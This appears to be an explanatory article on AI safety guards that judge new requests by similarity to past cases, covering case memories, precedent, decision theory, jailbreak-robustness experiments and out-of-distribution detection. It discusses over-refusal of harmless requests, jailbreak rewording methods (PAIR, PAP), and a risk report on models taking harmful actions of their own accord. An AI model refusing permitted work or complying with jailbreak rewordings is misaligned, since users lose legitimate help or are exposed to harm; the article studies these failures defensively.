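# How Safety Systems Based on Similarity to Past Cases Handle New Situations

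## How a safety decision by resemblance works

Developers and operators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to decide whether something is safe, such as a chatbot answering a request, a software agent deleting a file, or a company releasing a new model. Many of their methods work by resemblance. They compare the new request, task or model with ones that somebody has already judged, and apply the earlier judgement if the resemblance is close enough. Examples include filters that learn from known attacks, guards that look up precedents, and risk reports based on a new model's similarity to its predecessors.

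Some safety systems judge new situations by their resemblance to past cases because nobody can list every situation in advance. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) studies agents that must learn where some mistakes are permanent, as in driving or surgery. It notes that an agent in the real world will probably never meet exactly the same state twice, so a record of what to do in each state would never apply as it stands. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich et al., 2026) addresses the same difficulty in the workplace, where local privacy norms, company rules and users' expectations determine whether an AI agent may share a piece of information. Developers can hardly write all of that down before the system goes into use. General rules such as "Do not leak private information" don't remove the problem, because a person or program must still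 judge whether a particular disclosure counts as a leak, usually by looking at earlier cases. Deciding this way depends on *local generalization*, the assumption that a judgement which holds for one case probably holds for sufficiently similar ones.

### The five parts

These systems have five parts. The *case store* holds past inputs, tasks or models, each with the judgement someone made about it. The *representation* is the list of numbers or features the system uses to describe an input. The *similarity measure* scores how similar two descriptions are. The *decision rule* sets how much similarity is enough and what follows from it, usually with a *threshold*, a cut-off value on the score. The *fallback* covers inputs that are not close to any past case. The system may then refuse, stop, ask a person or pass the input to another judge.

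Suppose a guard describes every request to a chatbot by two numbers from 0 to 10, one for how alarming the wording is and one for how much technical detail the user wants. Its store holds three past requests. A reviewer judged a question about kitchen knives at (2, 1) and a request for bicycle repair instructions at (1, 5) to be safe, and a request for weapon-making instructions at (8, 7) to be harmful. The guard measures the straight-line distance from a new request to each stored one. If the nearest case is within 2 units, the guard copies that case's judgement. Otherwise it refuses the request.

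Two new requests arrive. One user gently asks for help talking a confused elderly relative into signing over her savings, which places the request at (3, 2). Another asks for a short summary of a violent crime novel, which is at (7, 1).

| New request | Distance to knife question (safe) | Distance to bicycle repair (safe) | Distance to weapon request (harmful) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings (3, 2), harmful | 1.4 | 3.6 | 7.1 | Answered |
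| Crime novel (7, 1), harmless | 5.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 | Refused |

Answering the request about the savings is a *missed novelty*, an error in which a system treats a new situation as a familiar one. Refusing to summarise the novel is a *false alarm*, an error in which a system flags a familiar or harmless situation as new or dangerous.

Moving the threshold does not fix this, because it would have to fall below 1.4 to stop the harmful request and rise to 5 to let the harmless one through. The problem is the representation, because neither of the two numbers that describe a request measures whether someone would be cheated. A third number could, but only if the designer had thought of fraud beforehand. Storing the savings request as a harmful case is not enough either. The guard would catch the next request like it, but would also start refusing innocent requests that land near (3, 2).

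### The same parts in three kinds of system

Some guardrails (separate models or filters that decide whether an input, output or action may pass) keep their cases in a memory that people can read. One example is LiSA, built by Kim and colleagues. It starts with a fixed base guardrail and collects users' reports of that guardrail's mistakes. It uses these reports to draft short policies, each with a recommended verdict. For example, one policy allows even professionals in confidential roles to share public information. When a new input arrives, LiSA retrieves the policies closest to it in meaning.

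A broad policy applies only if it is close enough to the new case and has a good enough record. The system counts the later cases that supported the policy, *s*, and those that contradicted it, *c*, and estimates the policy's accuracy pessimistically, using a low quantile of the probability distribution Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*). With the quantile at 5 per cent, a policy with one supporting case and none against scores 0.22, while one with twenty and none against scores 0.87. Policies that allow and policies that refuse have separate thresholds, so an operator can demand more evidence for permission than for refusal. Where similar cases have received opposite verdicts, the system adds narrower rules, which skip the accuracy test. If no broad policy passes and the system finds no narrow rule, the decision goes to the base guardrail, which is another automatic judge, not a person.

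Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, spell out the similarity measure of a comparable guard. A program converts the query and each stored case into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The likeness is then

*s* = 1 − *D*/2,

where *D* is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two lists. Lists that point the same way score 1, lists at right angles 0.5, and opposite ones 0. A language model next discards retrieved cases that match the query only in incidental wording, and the guard rules on the query with the remaining cases in view.

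Each MEMBRANE case pairs the conditions for blocking a request with the conditions for allowing a harmless one that looks like it. Choi and colleagues chose this design because memories that hold only attacks or refusal rules block whatever resembles what they have stored, as the invented guard does after storing the savings request. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks with harmless counterparts, rival guards with adaptive memories refused between 28 and 53 per cent of the harmless tasks, while MEMBRANE refused between 7 and 14 per cent. The benchmark suits MEMBRANE because its tasks come in the same kind of harmful and harmless pairs that MEMBRANE builds its memory from.

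A match can make a system more cautious without deciding the verdict. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a guard that moves the system into a more cautious mode when a similar past case has a high risk label or when the classifier had labelled that case with low confidence.

Trained filters have the same parts, but nobody can inspect their stored cases. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter trained on labelled examples, which are generated from plain-language rules naming permitted and restricted content. After training, the examples remain only through their effect on the filter's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Representation, similarity and decision merge into one computation. An ordinary classifier of this type also returns an answer for every input, however strange, so it has no fallback for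 unfamiliar inputs unless someone adds one. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it arranged for a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer queries on some topics. That fallback is triggered by signs of danger, not by a lack of similar cases. Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, including both justified and unjustified interventions.

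*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot's own refusals also work by resemblance. The researchers took harmful requests from a training set and removed the harmful part, leaving a harmless remainder, such as a request for help making a video. They then took a version of Llama 3 that seldom refused anything and trained it on the original harmful requests, paired with refusals, and on ordinary requests, paired with answers. The model refused under 4 per cent of the harmless remainders before this training and, in one setting, 71 per cent afterwards. When the researchers reworded the remainders to be less and less like the originals, refusals fell to 64 and then 45 per cent. The most distant rewordings also dropped some of the objects and actions, so the fall may partly reflect the loss of particular cues. But in a separate measurement on a Llama 2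 model, the harmless queries it refused were closer to the remainders in its internal representations than those it answered, which supports the explanation by similarity.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates the resulting false alarm with the question of how to kill a Python process, which is about stopping a program but shares wording with violent requests.

Whether two requests look similar can depend on which layer of the model is used to compare them. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each with its own representation of the text. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted harmful requests and harmless ones that merely sound risky at several layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The two groups looked distinct at layer 13 and overlapped more and more in deeper layers. The plots reduce thousands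 of dimensions to two, so the groups may still differ in ways the plots don't show.

In the third kind of system, the cases are whole models. In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) judged the risk that Claude Opus 4 would take harmful actions of its own accord to be very low. One of several reasons was the model's similarity to earlier models, a form of reasoning called a *continuity argument*. The case store was the record of those earlier models, mainly Claude Sonnet 3.7, in testing and in use. The representation was each model's design, training scale, capabilities and style of reasoning, and the similarity measure was the staff's assessment of how much the two models differed. The decision rule was a list of circumstances that would put the conclusion in doubt for a later model, such as a gain equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power. The fallback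 was further investigation or, for larger changes, a full revision of the report. Under these conditions, the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also allows safety decisions by resemblance. A developer may skip parts of the full risk assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must foresee no materially different way for harm to arise, know of no difference likely to raise the risk materially, and show that the model's benchmark scores are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible or harmless gains. A model that scores far below the reference model still meets the benchmark condition. If the reference model no longer qualifies as a reference, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment.

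### Four ways of being new

An input can be new only in form, as when a request that the system has judged before arrives in another language, another style or a disguise. Many jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model give help it was trained to refuse, are new in this way. An input can also be a new kind of request, whose purpose no stored case shares, however plainly the user words it. The request about the relative's savings was a new kind of request for a guard whose stored cases covered only knives, bicycles and weapons.

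Familiar actions can also occur in new contexts. Deleting a file may be routine in one folder but cause serious damage in another. Kim and colleagues note that coworkers may share routine details freely, but that sharing a client's insurance information requires a clear reason. A guard that receives only the proposed action cannot distinguish such cases. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, therefore also receives the user's original instruction and the current state of the screen.

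Lastly, the model itself may have gained a new ability while requests and contexts stay the same. The research group Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Mythos Preview showed a leap in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. If a reviewer allowed a request for such help because the model's answer would have been useless, that judgement no longer holds once the model improves. Developers watch for such jumps by comparing them with past ones. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, August 2026) reported that an unreleased Anthropic model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but that its gain was not the same as the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

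Machine learning researchers classify new situations somewhat differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as *in-distribution* when the joint probabilities *P*(*X*, *Y*) of inputs *X* and right answers *Y* are the same as in training, and as *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when they differ. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, *P*(*X*), changes, but the right answer for any given input, *P*(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. Under *semantic shift*, a kind of input appears that was not in the training data. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), familiar categories at night are an example of covariate shift, and a bicycle is an example of semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle category.

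A known request in a new form is a covariate shift, and a new kind of request is a semantic shift. New contexts and new model abilities fit these categories less well. If the representation leaves out the context or the model's abilities, the input looks the same as before and only the right answer has changed, so a detector that checks for unusual inputs can't detect the change.

Such a detector gives each input a score and flags the input as OOD when the score passes a threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random new input above a random familiar one. Suppose two new inputs score 5.0 and 1.4, and two familiar ones score 2.0 and 0.5. The new input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a new and a familiar input, so the AUROC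 is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.537 for one common method when it was used to detect dogs as new to an image classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks.

A deployed guard has to run at one threshold, and it can perform poorly there despite a respectable AUROC. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for such detectors, therefore also reports the false positive rate at the threshold where a detector catches 95 per cent of the positives.

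## Reasoning from past cases and the assumption behind it

People reasoned from past cases long before they built AI systems. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace the practice to theologians and lawyers of the fourteenth to seventeenth centuries, who settled moral questions by examining the circumstances of particular cases. They also trace it to the common law, where principles develop from courts' decisions. Computer scientists later turned the practice into a programming method called *case-based reasoning*. In a 1994 survey, Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described it as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain.

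Suppose a chatbot for legal questions works this way. One of its stored cases is a question from the owner of a free mobile game who sells players' data and wants to know what legal strategy to follow. Reviewers decided it was appropriate to answer broadly, without specific claims about the law. Now the owner of another free game asks the same question and mentions that most of her players are under twelve.

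The program *retrieves* the stored case most similar to the new question, which is the one about the first game. It *reuses* that case's judgement and gives a broad answer. A lawyer then reads the exchange and *revises* the result, because the broad answer leaves out what this owner most needs to know, which is that special privacy rules protect children. Finally, the program *retains* the corrected case for the next question about a children's game.

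Retrieval alone doesn't reveal that a situation is new, because some stored case is always the nearest, and without a threshold the program will use it. Any resulting mistake is caught only at revision, and only if someone sees the answer and knows enough to object. By then an agent may already have deleted a database, and the correction can only help with later cases. A program that stores its own verdicts without revision does worse, because each mistake becomes a precedent for others. LiSA reduces this danger by checking each broad policy's record.

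### How courts use precedent

Courts have the most developed practice of deciding by past cases, and they also have ways to handle cases that no past decision fits. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives a simplified description of the process. A judge first works out which legal questions a new case raises, such as a claim by someone who slipped and fell. She looks at the rules in statutes or the constitution, and then at precedents, which are earlier decisions that applied those rules to particular facts. She extracts a pattern from these, applies it to the facts of the new case and gives her reasons, which later judges can use. Precedent can bind judges in common-law countries, so a judge sometimes has to follow a decision she disagrees with.

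A judge can decline to follow a precedent by *distinguishing* it, which means showing that the new case differs from the old one in a way that matters. Suppose a court once ordered a shop to compensate a customer who slipped on oil that staff had left on the floor all morning. In a new claim, a customer slipped on oil that another shopper had spilled ten seconds earlier. The accidents look almost identical, but the shop can argue that the earlier decision depended on the staff having had time to clean up. If the judge agrees, she can rule for the shop without contradicting the precedent.

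To distinguish a precedent, a judge needs to know why the earlier court decided as it did. A program that stores only facts and verdicts can compare cases only by surface similarity. MEMBRANE's paired conditions for blocking and allowing are closer to the reasons a judge uses.

Sometimes precedent doesn't settle a case, because several possible rules fit the earlier decisions equally well or because the new case is unlike all of them. The judge then turns to considerations outside the earlier cases, such as justice, equity, policy or principle. Caputo quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that courts in this position must strike a balance "between competing interests". The more a case differs from precedent, the more such values contribute to the decision.

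Court procedure also helps to show when a case differs from past ones. The side that would lose under a precedent has a strong reason to look for differences, and a higher court can often correct the judge afterwards. When an automatic guard follows the nearest stored case, nobody is there to argue that it is the wrong one.

Caputo argues more broadly that jurisprudence, the study of how judges should decide, and alignment, the effort to make AI models act on human values, have the same structure. Training data corresponds to precedent, a prompt to a new case, and the model's output to something like a ruling. Where several outputs would fit the training data, alignment is meant to supply the values for choosing between them. Caputo pairs training models on a written constitution with Ronald Dworkin's theory of law, which centres on principles, and alignment through cases with Cass Sunstein's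 account of law as reasoning by analogy.

The parallel between judges and models helps show that rules and cases depend on each other, but it is weakest when a case has no precedent. A judge can say so and explain which values she relied on. A model generates its output by the same computation whether or not its training data contained anything similar, and nothing in that computation indicates that a case is new.

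### Scoring actions by their past results

Economists have given this kind of reasoning an exact form. In the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, a decision maker lists the possible states of the world and the outcome of each action in each state. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, offer an alternative for situations where nobody can draw up such a list. They had introduced the idea in *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995). A case consists of a past problem *q*, the act *a* that the decision maker chose, and the result *r*. Facing a new problem *p*, the decision maker scores each available act by

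*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*(*p*, *q*) · *u*(*r*),

where the sum runs over the past cases in which she chose *a*, *s*(*p*, *q*) is the similarity of the old problem to the new one, and *u*(*r*) is the value of the result. She picks the act with the highest score.

For example, a software agent might have to choose between deleting a folder at once and asking its user first. It has deleted folders twice before. One deletion went well (+1) and has a similarity of 0.9 to the present case, while the other destroyed somebody's work (−4) and has a similarity of 0.2. Deleting therefore scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.1. The agent has asked once before, in a case with a similarity of 0.5, and the interruption annoyed the user (−1), so asking scores 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. Deleting has the higher score, so the agent deletes the folder.

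If the next folder is unlike any in memory, every similarity is 0 and both acts score 0. The theory then gives no reason to prefer asking over deleting.

An act that the agent has never tried also scores 0, even on a familiar problem. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the zero point the *aspiration level*, a result that leaves the decision maker neither pleased nor disappointed. Suppose the agent could also move the first folder to a storage service it has never used. That option scores 0, which ranks it above asking the user, because asking has had mildly disappointing results. This ranking is wrong when an unknown act might do permanent damage. A designer can correct it by giving untried acts a large negative default score, but that score comes from the designer's caution, not from the cases.

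Because the formula adds up results, many remote cases can also outweigh one close case. A hundred successful deletions, each with a similarity of 0.01, together contribute 1.0, more than a single success with a similarity of 0.9.

The two economists themselves found the default implausible. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997), they give the example of a woman choosing between a house in a neighbourhood where she once owned a home and a house somewhere she doesn't know. She has lived in neither house, so the original formula gives both the same score, although her experience obviously bears on one of them. Their revised formula compares whole pairs of problem and act:

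*U*(*a*) = Σ *s*((*p*, *a*), (*q*, *b*)) · *u*(*r*).

With this revision, an untried act can be scored using the results of similar acts. Comparing problem-act pairs also finds similarities that comparing problems alone would miss. For example, driving on the left in New York is similar to driving on the right in London, because both go against the traffic. But the basic difficulty remains, because an act in a situation with no similar pair on record still scores 0.

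Many prediction methods use a weighted average instead of a sum. In the version that Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, analyse, the estimate for a new case is

*y* = Σ *s*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *s*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is the outcome of past case *i* and *s*ᵢ is its similarity to the new one. Similarity falls off exponentially with the square of the distance. The formula needs a default for the situation in which all similarities are 0, but with ordinary finite weights an exponential never quite reaches 0, so the default never comes into play.

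Dividing by the total similarity can produce a definite answer from almost no evidence. Suppose the nearest past case was safe and lies 10 units away, while the next nearest was harmful and lies 11 units away. With a weight of 1, their similarities are e⁻¹⁰⁰ and e⁻¹²¹, both almost zero. But the first is about 1.3 billion times the second, so the estimated risk is almost exactly zero. The division hides the fact that no stored case was close. A program can detect this by checking the total before dividing, and use a fallback when the total is too small.

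### A bound on how far a judgement carries

All these formulas assume local generalization. One can write the assumption as a limit on how much the risk may differ between two situations *x* and *y*:

|risk(*x*) − risk(*y*)| ≤ *L* · *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here *d* is the distance between the two descriptions, and the constant *L* is the most that the risk can change per unit of distance. Mathematicians call this condition *Lipschitz continuity*.

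Suppose reviewers have established that one request carries a 1 per cent risk of serious harm, and that *L* is 5 percentage points per unit. The bound then limits the risk of other requests as follows.

| Distance from the known request | Highest risk the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 20 | 100% |

An operator who tolerates a risk of 5 per cent can rely on the known request only for new requests within 0.8 units of it. At 5 units the bound is too loose to justify permitting a request, and at 20 it rules out no level of risk. The distant request may still be harmless, but this past case is no evidence either way.

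In practice the operator does not know the value of *L*, which has to be large enough for the most abrupt change in risk anywhere. In the invented guard with two features, the safe question about kitchen knives and the harmful request about the relative's savings were 1.4 units apart. If the first has a risk of 0 and the second a risk of 1, *L* must be at least 0.71 per unit. The bound then guarantees a risk below 5 per cent only within 0.07 units of a safe case, on scales that run from 0 to 10. If a safe request and a harmful one had the same values for both features, no value of *L* would satisfy the bound.

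Adding features can separate such requests, but the operator then needs more cases. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 10 and each past case covers a box one unit wide along every feature. Covering every possible request would take a hundred well-placed cases with two features and ten billion with ten.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build their theorems on asking for help on a related assumption about actions. Their agent can consult a mentor, who would choose the action π(*x*) in situation *x*. Writing μ(*x*, *a*) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, they assume

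|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*y*))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *y*‖.

The left-hand side is how much it matters if the agent, in situation *x*, takes the action the mentor recommended for *y* instead of the one the mentor would recommend for *x*. The assumption requires that this difference grow no faster than the distance between the two situations. If the mentor always chooses the best action, the assumption implies Lipschitz continuity.

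Plaut and colleagues point out that without an assumption like this, an agent that can learn only by trying things cannot tell whether an untried action leads to "paradise or disaster". Their algorithm doesn't need to know *L*, or which representation satisfies the bound, as long as one exists. A guard that measures distance in one fixed embedding needs a stronger assumption, that the bound holds in that embedding.

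### Goodman's objection

Nothing so far determines which representation is right. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970, reprinted 1972) that we can't use similarity itself to choose one. If sharing one property is enough to make two things similar, everything is similar to everything else, and if they have to share all their properties, no two things are similar.

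Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Goodman treats a property as a class of things, so having a property means belonging to a class. In a universe of three objects, any two share exactly two classes, one containing only that pair and one containing all three. In a universe of *n* objects, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so by this count every pair is equally similar.

Dismissing most of these classes as artificial, such as the class consisting of a teacup and the Moon, means starting to choose which properties matter, as Goodman says one must. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander notices the shape, size and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about their destination and ownership. Which two bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and for what purpose.

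The same problem affects predictions. Goodman was willing to guarantee that the future will resemble the past, but he couldn't say in which respect. If a straight line passes through every measurement so far, so do countless curves, and each gives a different next value. Likewise, any number of rules fit all of a guard's past verdicts but give different verdicts on the next request.

Resemblance between pairs can also mislead when a store of cases grows one case at a time. Goodman imagines three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. If we add a fourth disc, half yellow and half green, it shares yellow with two of the others but has no colour in common with the red and blue one. Similarly, if a program copies a verdict from each case to the next similar one, the verdict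 can reach a case that lacks the feature that first justified it.

Goodman thought similarity was both indispensable and unreliable. He accepted calling two things similar once someone has specified in what respect, but then the word adds little, since two bags that are similar in weight just weigh about the same. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a measure that adds up the features two things share and subtracts those that only one of them has, with weights that can vary. This makes similarity precise, but only after someone has listed the features and set the weights.

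### Letting experts or experience choose

Experts can list the details that matter in a case, as the Case Repositories proposal shows with legal advice. Feng and colleagues collected 33 questions, many from an online legal advice forum, and discussed them with 20 legal experts in six workshops. The experts saw five styles of reply, ranging from a warning about a content violation to a specific answer with facts, and explained what would make each one appropriate. For a question from the owner of a mobile game, they wanted to know where the company operated, what kind of data it collected, what its advertisers collected, what its terms of service said and whether children played the game.

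GPT-4 then wrote variations on each question along these dimensions. In one version the advertisers collect no data, in another they collect data separately, and in a third they share it with the company. Members of the public then rate how appropriate and how harmful each style of reply would be, and can edit unclear cases. The repository stays outside the model so a different model or community can use it.

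Experts can extend a store of past cases to cover some new situations. A lawyer can say that children's privacy matters even if no stored question mentions a child, because she knows the law and not just the earlier questions.

GPT-4, though, varies cases only along dimensions that an expert has already named. A harm that depends on something no expert thought of stays outside the repository, however many variations the model writes. Feng and colleagues also regard ambiguous cases, and cases on which people hold no firm view, as poor precedents. This is sensible for building a reliable repository, but it may leave the fewest precedents for the situations that are hardest to judge.

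People can also learn from past outcomes which features should count towards similarity. The economists Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) call this *second-order induction*, as distinct from ordinary induction, which predicts from similar cases. They give the example of judging the quality of cars. Children may compare cars by colour, while adults have learned that make is a better guide, since cars of the same colour vary widely in quality.

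In their 2019 model, each feature *j* has a weight *w*ⱼ, and the similarity of two cases is

*s* = exp(−Σ *w*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ)²).

A feature with a weight of 0 has no effect on how similar two cases are, and a large weight makes even a small difference in that feature matter a lot. The learner removes each past case in turn, predicts its outcome from the remaining cases and measures the error. It looks for the weights that minimize the sum of the average squared error and a small penalty for each feature with a weight above 0.

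Argenziano and Gilboa prove that a learner with enough observations will almost certainly find the features that matter, provided that the outcome depends continuously on a fixed set of features and the observations cover the whole range of those features. Different learners will then arrive at similar predictions. Boiling water is an example, because anyone can repeat the experiment at many temperatures and pressures.

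Revolutions are different because there have been few of them and almost any feature might be relevant. When features greatly outnumber observations, very different sets of features will very probably explain the past equally well, with no best explanation that combines them. Two guards could then give the same verdict on every stored case but different verdicts on the next request. Even where a single best set of weights exists, finding it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large problem.

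Suppose a store holds a thousand requests, and none of them involves a third person whom the user might cheat. A feature that records such a person has the value 0 in every stored case. Its weight therefore has no effect on the error, and the penalty for using a feature makes 0 the best weight. The request about the relative's savings has the value 1 for this feature, but the learned measure gives no weight to the one feature that sets the request apart. The favourable theorem does not cover new kinds of case like this one, because it requires observations from the whole range of every feature.

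Once somebody has judged such a request, the system can improve quickly. In *Learning What is Similar* (2018), Argenziano and Gilboa argue that a single precedent can change how much weight people give to other past cases, as well as adding to the count of how often something has happened. The first fraud case in a store might lead the system to give weight to the third-person feature from then on, but the system has to handle that first case without relying on the feature.

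So the reply to Goodman works for new combinations of familiar features and for new values of features that experts know are important. It fails when the decisive feature has never varied in the data and no expert has thought to include it.

### Training on cases and training on rules

Written rules are an alternative to past cases, and they can apply to a request that resembles no stored case. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in language models in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They started from *deliberative alignment*, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. They suspected that detailed rules make a model rigid. For example, a model that follows a rule against helping with cyberattacks would refuse to help a teacher who wants students to attack a simple practice website on the teacher's own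 server.

The researchers wrote detailed rules covering twelve categories of harm, including violent crime, privacy and elections. They first put these rules into the prompts of three open models without further training. The comparison prompt combined very short rules, such as an instruction to respect social norms and the law, with illustrative cases. They tested the models on 313 harmful requests, both in their original wording and as reworded by two automated jailbreak methods, PAIR and PAP. The table shows the percentage of reworded requests that each model complied with.

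| Model and jailbreak method | No safety instructions | Detailed rules | Short rules and cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 44.4 | 78.3 | 72.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, PAP | 19.4 | 62.3 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, PAIR | 33.6 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 70B, PAP | 39.3 | 51.1 | 38.8 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR | 84.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAP | 48.7 | 26.9 | 19.8 |

Short rules with cases did better than detailed rules by 3 to 12 percentage points in every row, but the choice of model mattered more. Deepthought-8B, which is built to reason before answering, became much safer with either prompt, while the smaller Llama model became much less safe with both. The detailed rules also made all three models less helpful with harmless requests.

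The advantage is hard to attribute to the cases themselves because the two prompts differed in length as well as content, and the experiment had no version with short rules and no cases. Jin and colleagues suspect that a long specification may impair reasoning in some open models. Stronger models might follow the detailed rules better.

Next, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Deepthought-8B on 500 examples, each consisting of a harmful request, reasoning and a reply. In one version, the reasoning cited the detailed rules for the relevant category. In the other, the model had written the reasoning while shown the short rules and cases. Training on cases again did better under both jailbreak methods, by 1 to 9 points. Training the models to refuse outright, without reasoning, gave lower compliance than either version in three of the four jailbreak comparisons, but it also led the models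 to refuse many harmless requests.

Some of the case-based examples were poor. They contained a bare refusal, or reasoning that ended in compliance. To improve on them, Jin and colleagues developed *Case-Augmented Deliberative Alignment* (CADA), which uses reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries out responses and receives rewards. They took harmful requests from a public dataset, selected up to 100 from each of the twelve categories, and drew a training set of 500 from these. With short rules and relevant cases in its prompt, the model writes its reasoning and a reply to each request. It receives

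- −1 if it complies,
- 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning,
- 1 if it refuses and gives reasoning.

The program then subtracts a running average of recent rewards from each reward. If that average is 0.4, a reasoned refusal counts as +0.6, a bare refusal as −0.4 and compliance as −1.4. Training makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. A penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour limits side effects.

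On the same 313 requests, CADA reduced Llama's compliance from 44.4 to 20.4 per cent under PAIR and from 19.4 to 8.1 per cent under PAP. Deepthought-8B's compliance fell from 48.7 to 23.0 per cent under PAP, but only from 84.0 to 76.2 per cent under PAIR. CADA also had the lowest compliance of the methods compared on two other sets of harmful requests. Scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

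The models also answered slightly more of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The share rose from 88.0 to 89.1 per cent for Llama, or about three requests, and from 88.8 to 91.2 per cent for Deepthought-8B, or six requests. Even a small gain is notable because the training requests were all ones the models should refuse, so the models were never rewarded for recognising a harmless one.

These results don't show that CADA is better than written rules, because Jin and colleagues never used the same reinforcement learning with the detailed rules. They compared CADA with the untrained models and with two other ways of training on case-based reasoning. Only the earlier comparisons tested rules against cases directly, and they found smaller differences.

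The tests also don't contain cases shown to be far from the training cases. The jailbreaks present harmful requests in a new form. The researchers could have tested a new kind of request by training on eleven of the twelve categories and testing on the other, but they trained on all twelve. They didn't measure how far the test requests were from the training requests, and they report results for whole benchmarks, not by category.

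The researchers also removed the most promising data for such a test. Of the 15,582 requests that the public dataset marks as unsafe, they discarded 2,499 that GPT-4o placed in none of the twelve categories. GPT-4o could label such a request either as safe or as harmful in some other way. Any requests in the second group would have been examples of harms that neither the rules nor the training cases covered.

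Jin and colleagues argue that a long list of hazards draws a model's attention to those hazards, so that it overlooks unlisted ones. The example they give doesn't support this well. A model with the detailed rules answered a question about the methods of professional killers after reasoning that the question violated none of the listed prohibitions. But the list included violent crime, so the model misapplied an existing rule rather than encountering a harm the list omitted.

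The wording of the rules offers a simpler explanation for any failure on unlisted harms. The rules tell the model to comply with every request that doesn't violate them, including requests for harms they omit. The prompt with cases tells the model to decide by whether the request is safe, without limiting refusals to a fixed list. A model might respond quite differently to a new kind of harm if its rulebook told it to refuse or ask a person when no rule clearly applied, but nobody has run that comparison here.

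The one advantage of rules over cases is that they can cover a new request that resembles nothing in the store. A ban on helping people cheat vulnerable relatives covers the savings request however politely the user phrases it. But someone must foresee the harm to write the ban. Caputo cites Hart's two reasons why this is difficult: lawmakers don't know all the facts the future will bring, and they haven't decided exactly what they would want in circumstances they have never considered.

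A broader rule, such as a ban on causing harm, doesn't require foresight, but the model would have to use earlier cases to apply it, as with the rule against leaking private information. A fair test of rules against cases would therefore omit one kind of harm from both the rules and the cases, give both systems the same fallback, and measure compliance as requests become less similar to anything in the training data.

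## Detecting that an input is new

A fallback needs a trigger, usually an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Many detectors take their score from a classifier already trained to sort familiar inputs into categories, and their designers set them up without examples of new data. Researchers test them mostly on images, because they can easily leave a whole category out of the training data and check whether the detector flags it later.

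### What the scores measure

An image classifier reduces each picture *x* to a list of features, *e*(*x*). From these it computes one number for each category *k*, called a *logit* and written *f*ₖ(*x*). It then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(*k* | *x*) = exp(*f*ₖ(*x*)) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*)).

The simplest score is the largest of these, the *maximum softmax probability*. A detector flags the picture if this number is low.

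Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs has learned to tell them apart by snout length. Given a picture of an airplane with a long nose, it outputs logits of 5 for dog and 1 for cat. The probability of "dog" is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹), or 98 per cent. A cat half hidden behind a sofa gets logits of 2 for cat and 1.5 for dog, so its highest probability is 62 per cent. A detector that flags inputs as new when their highest probability is below 90 per cent accepts the airplane and flags the cat. The highest probability measures how clearly one known category beats the others. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, they can't both be low, even when neither category fits.

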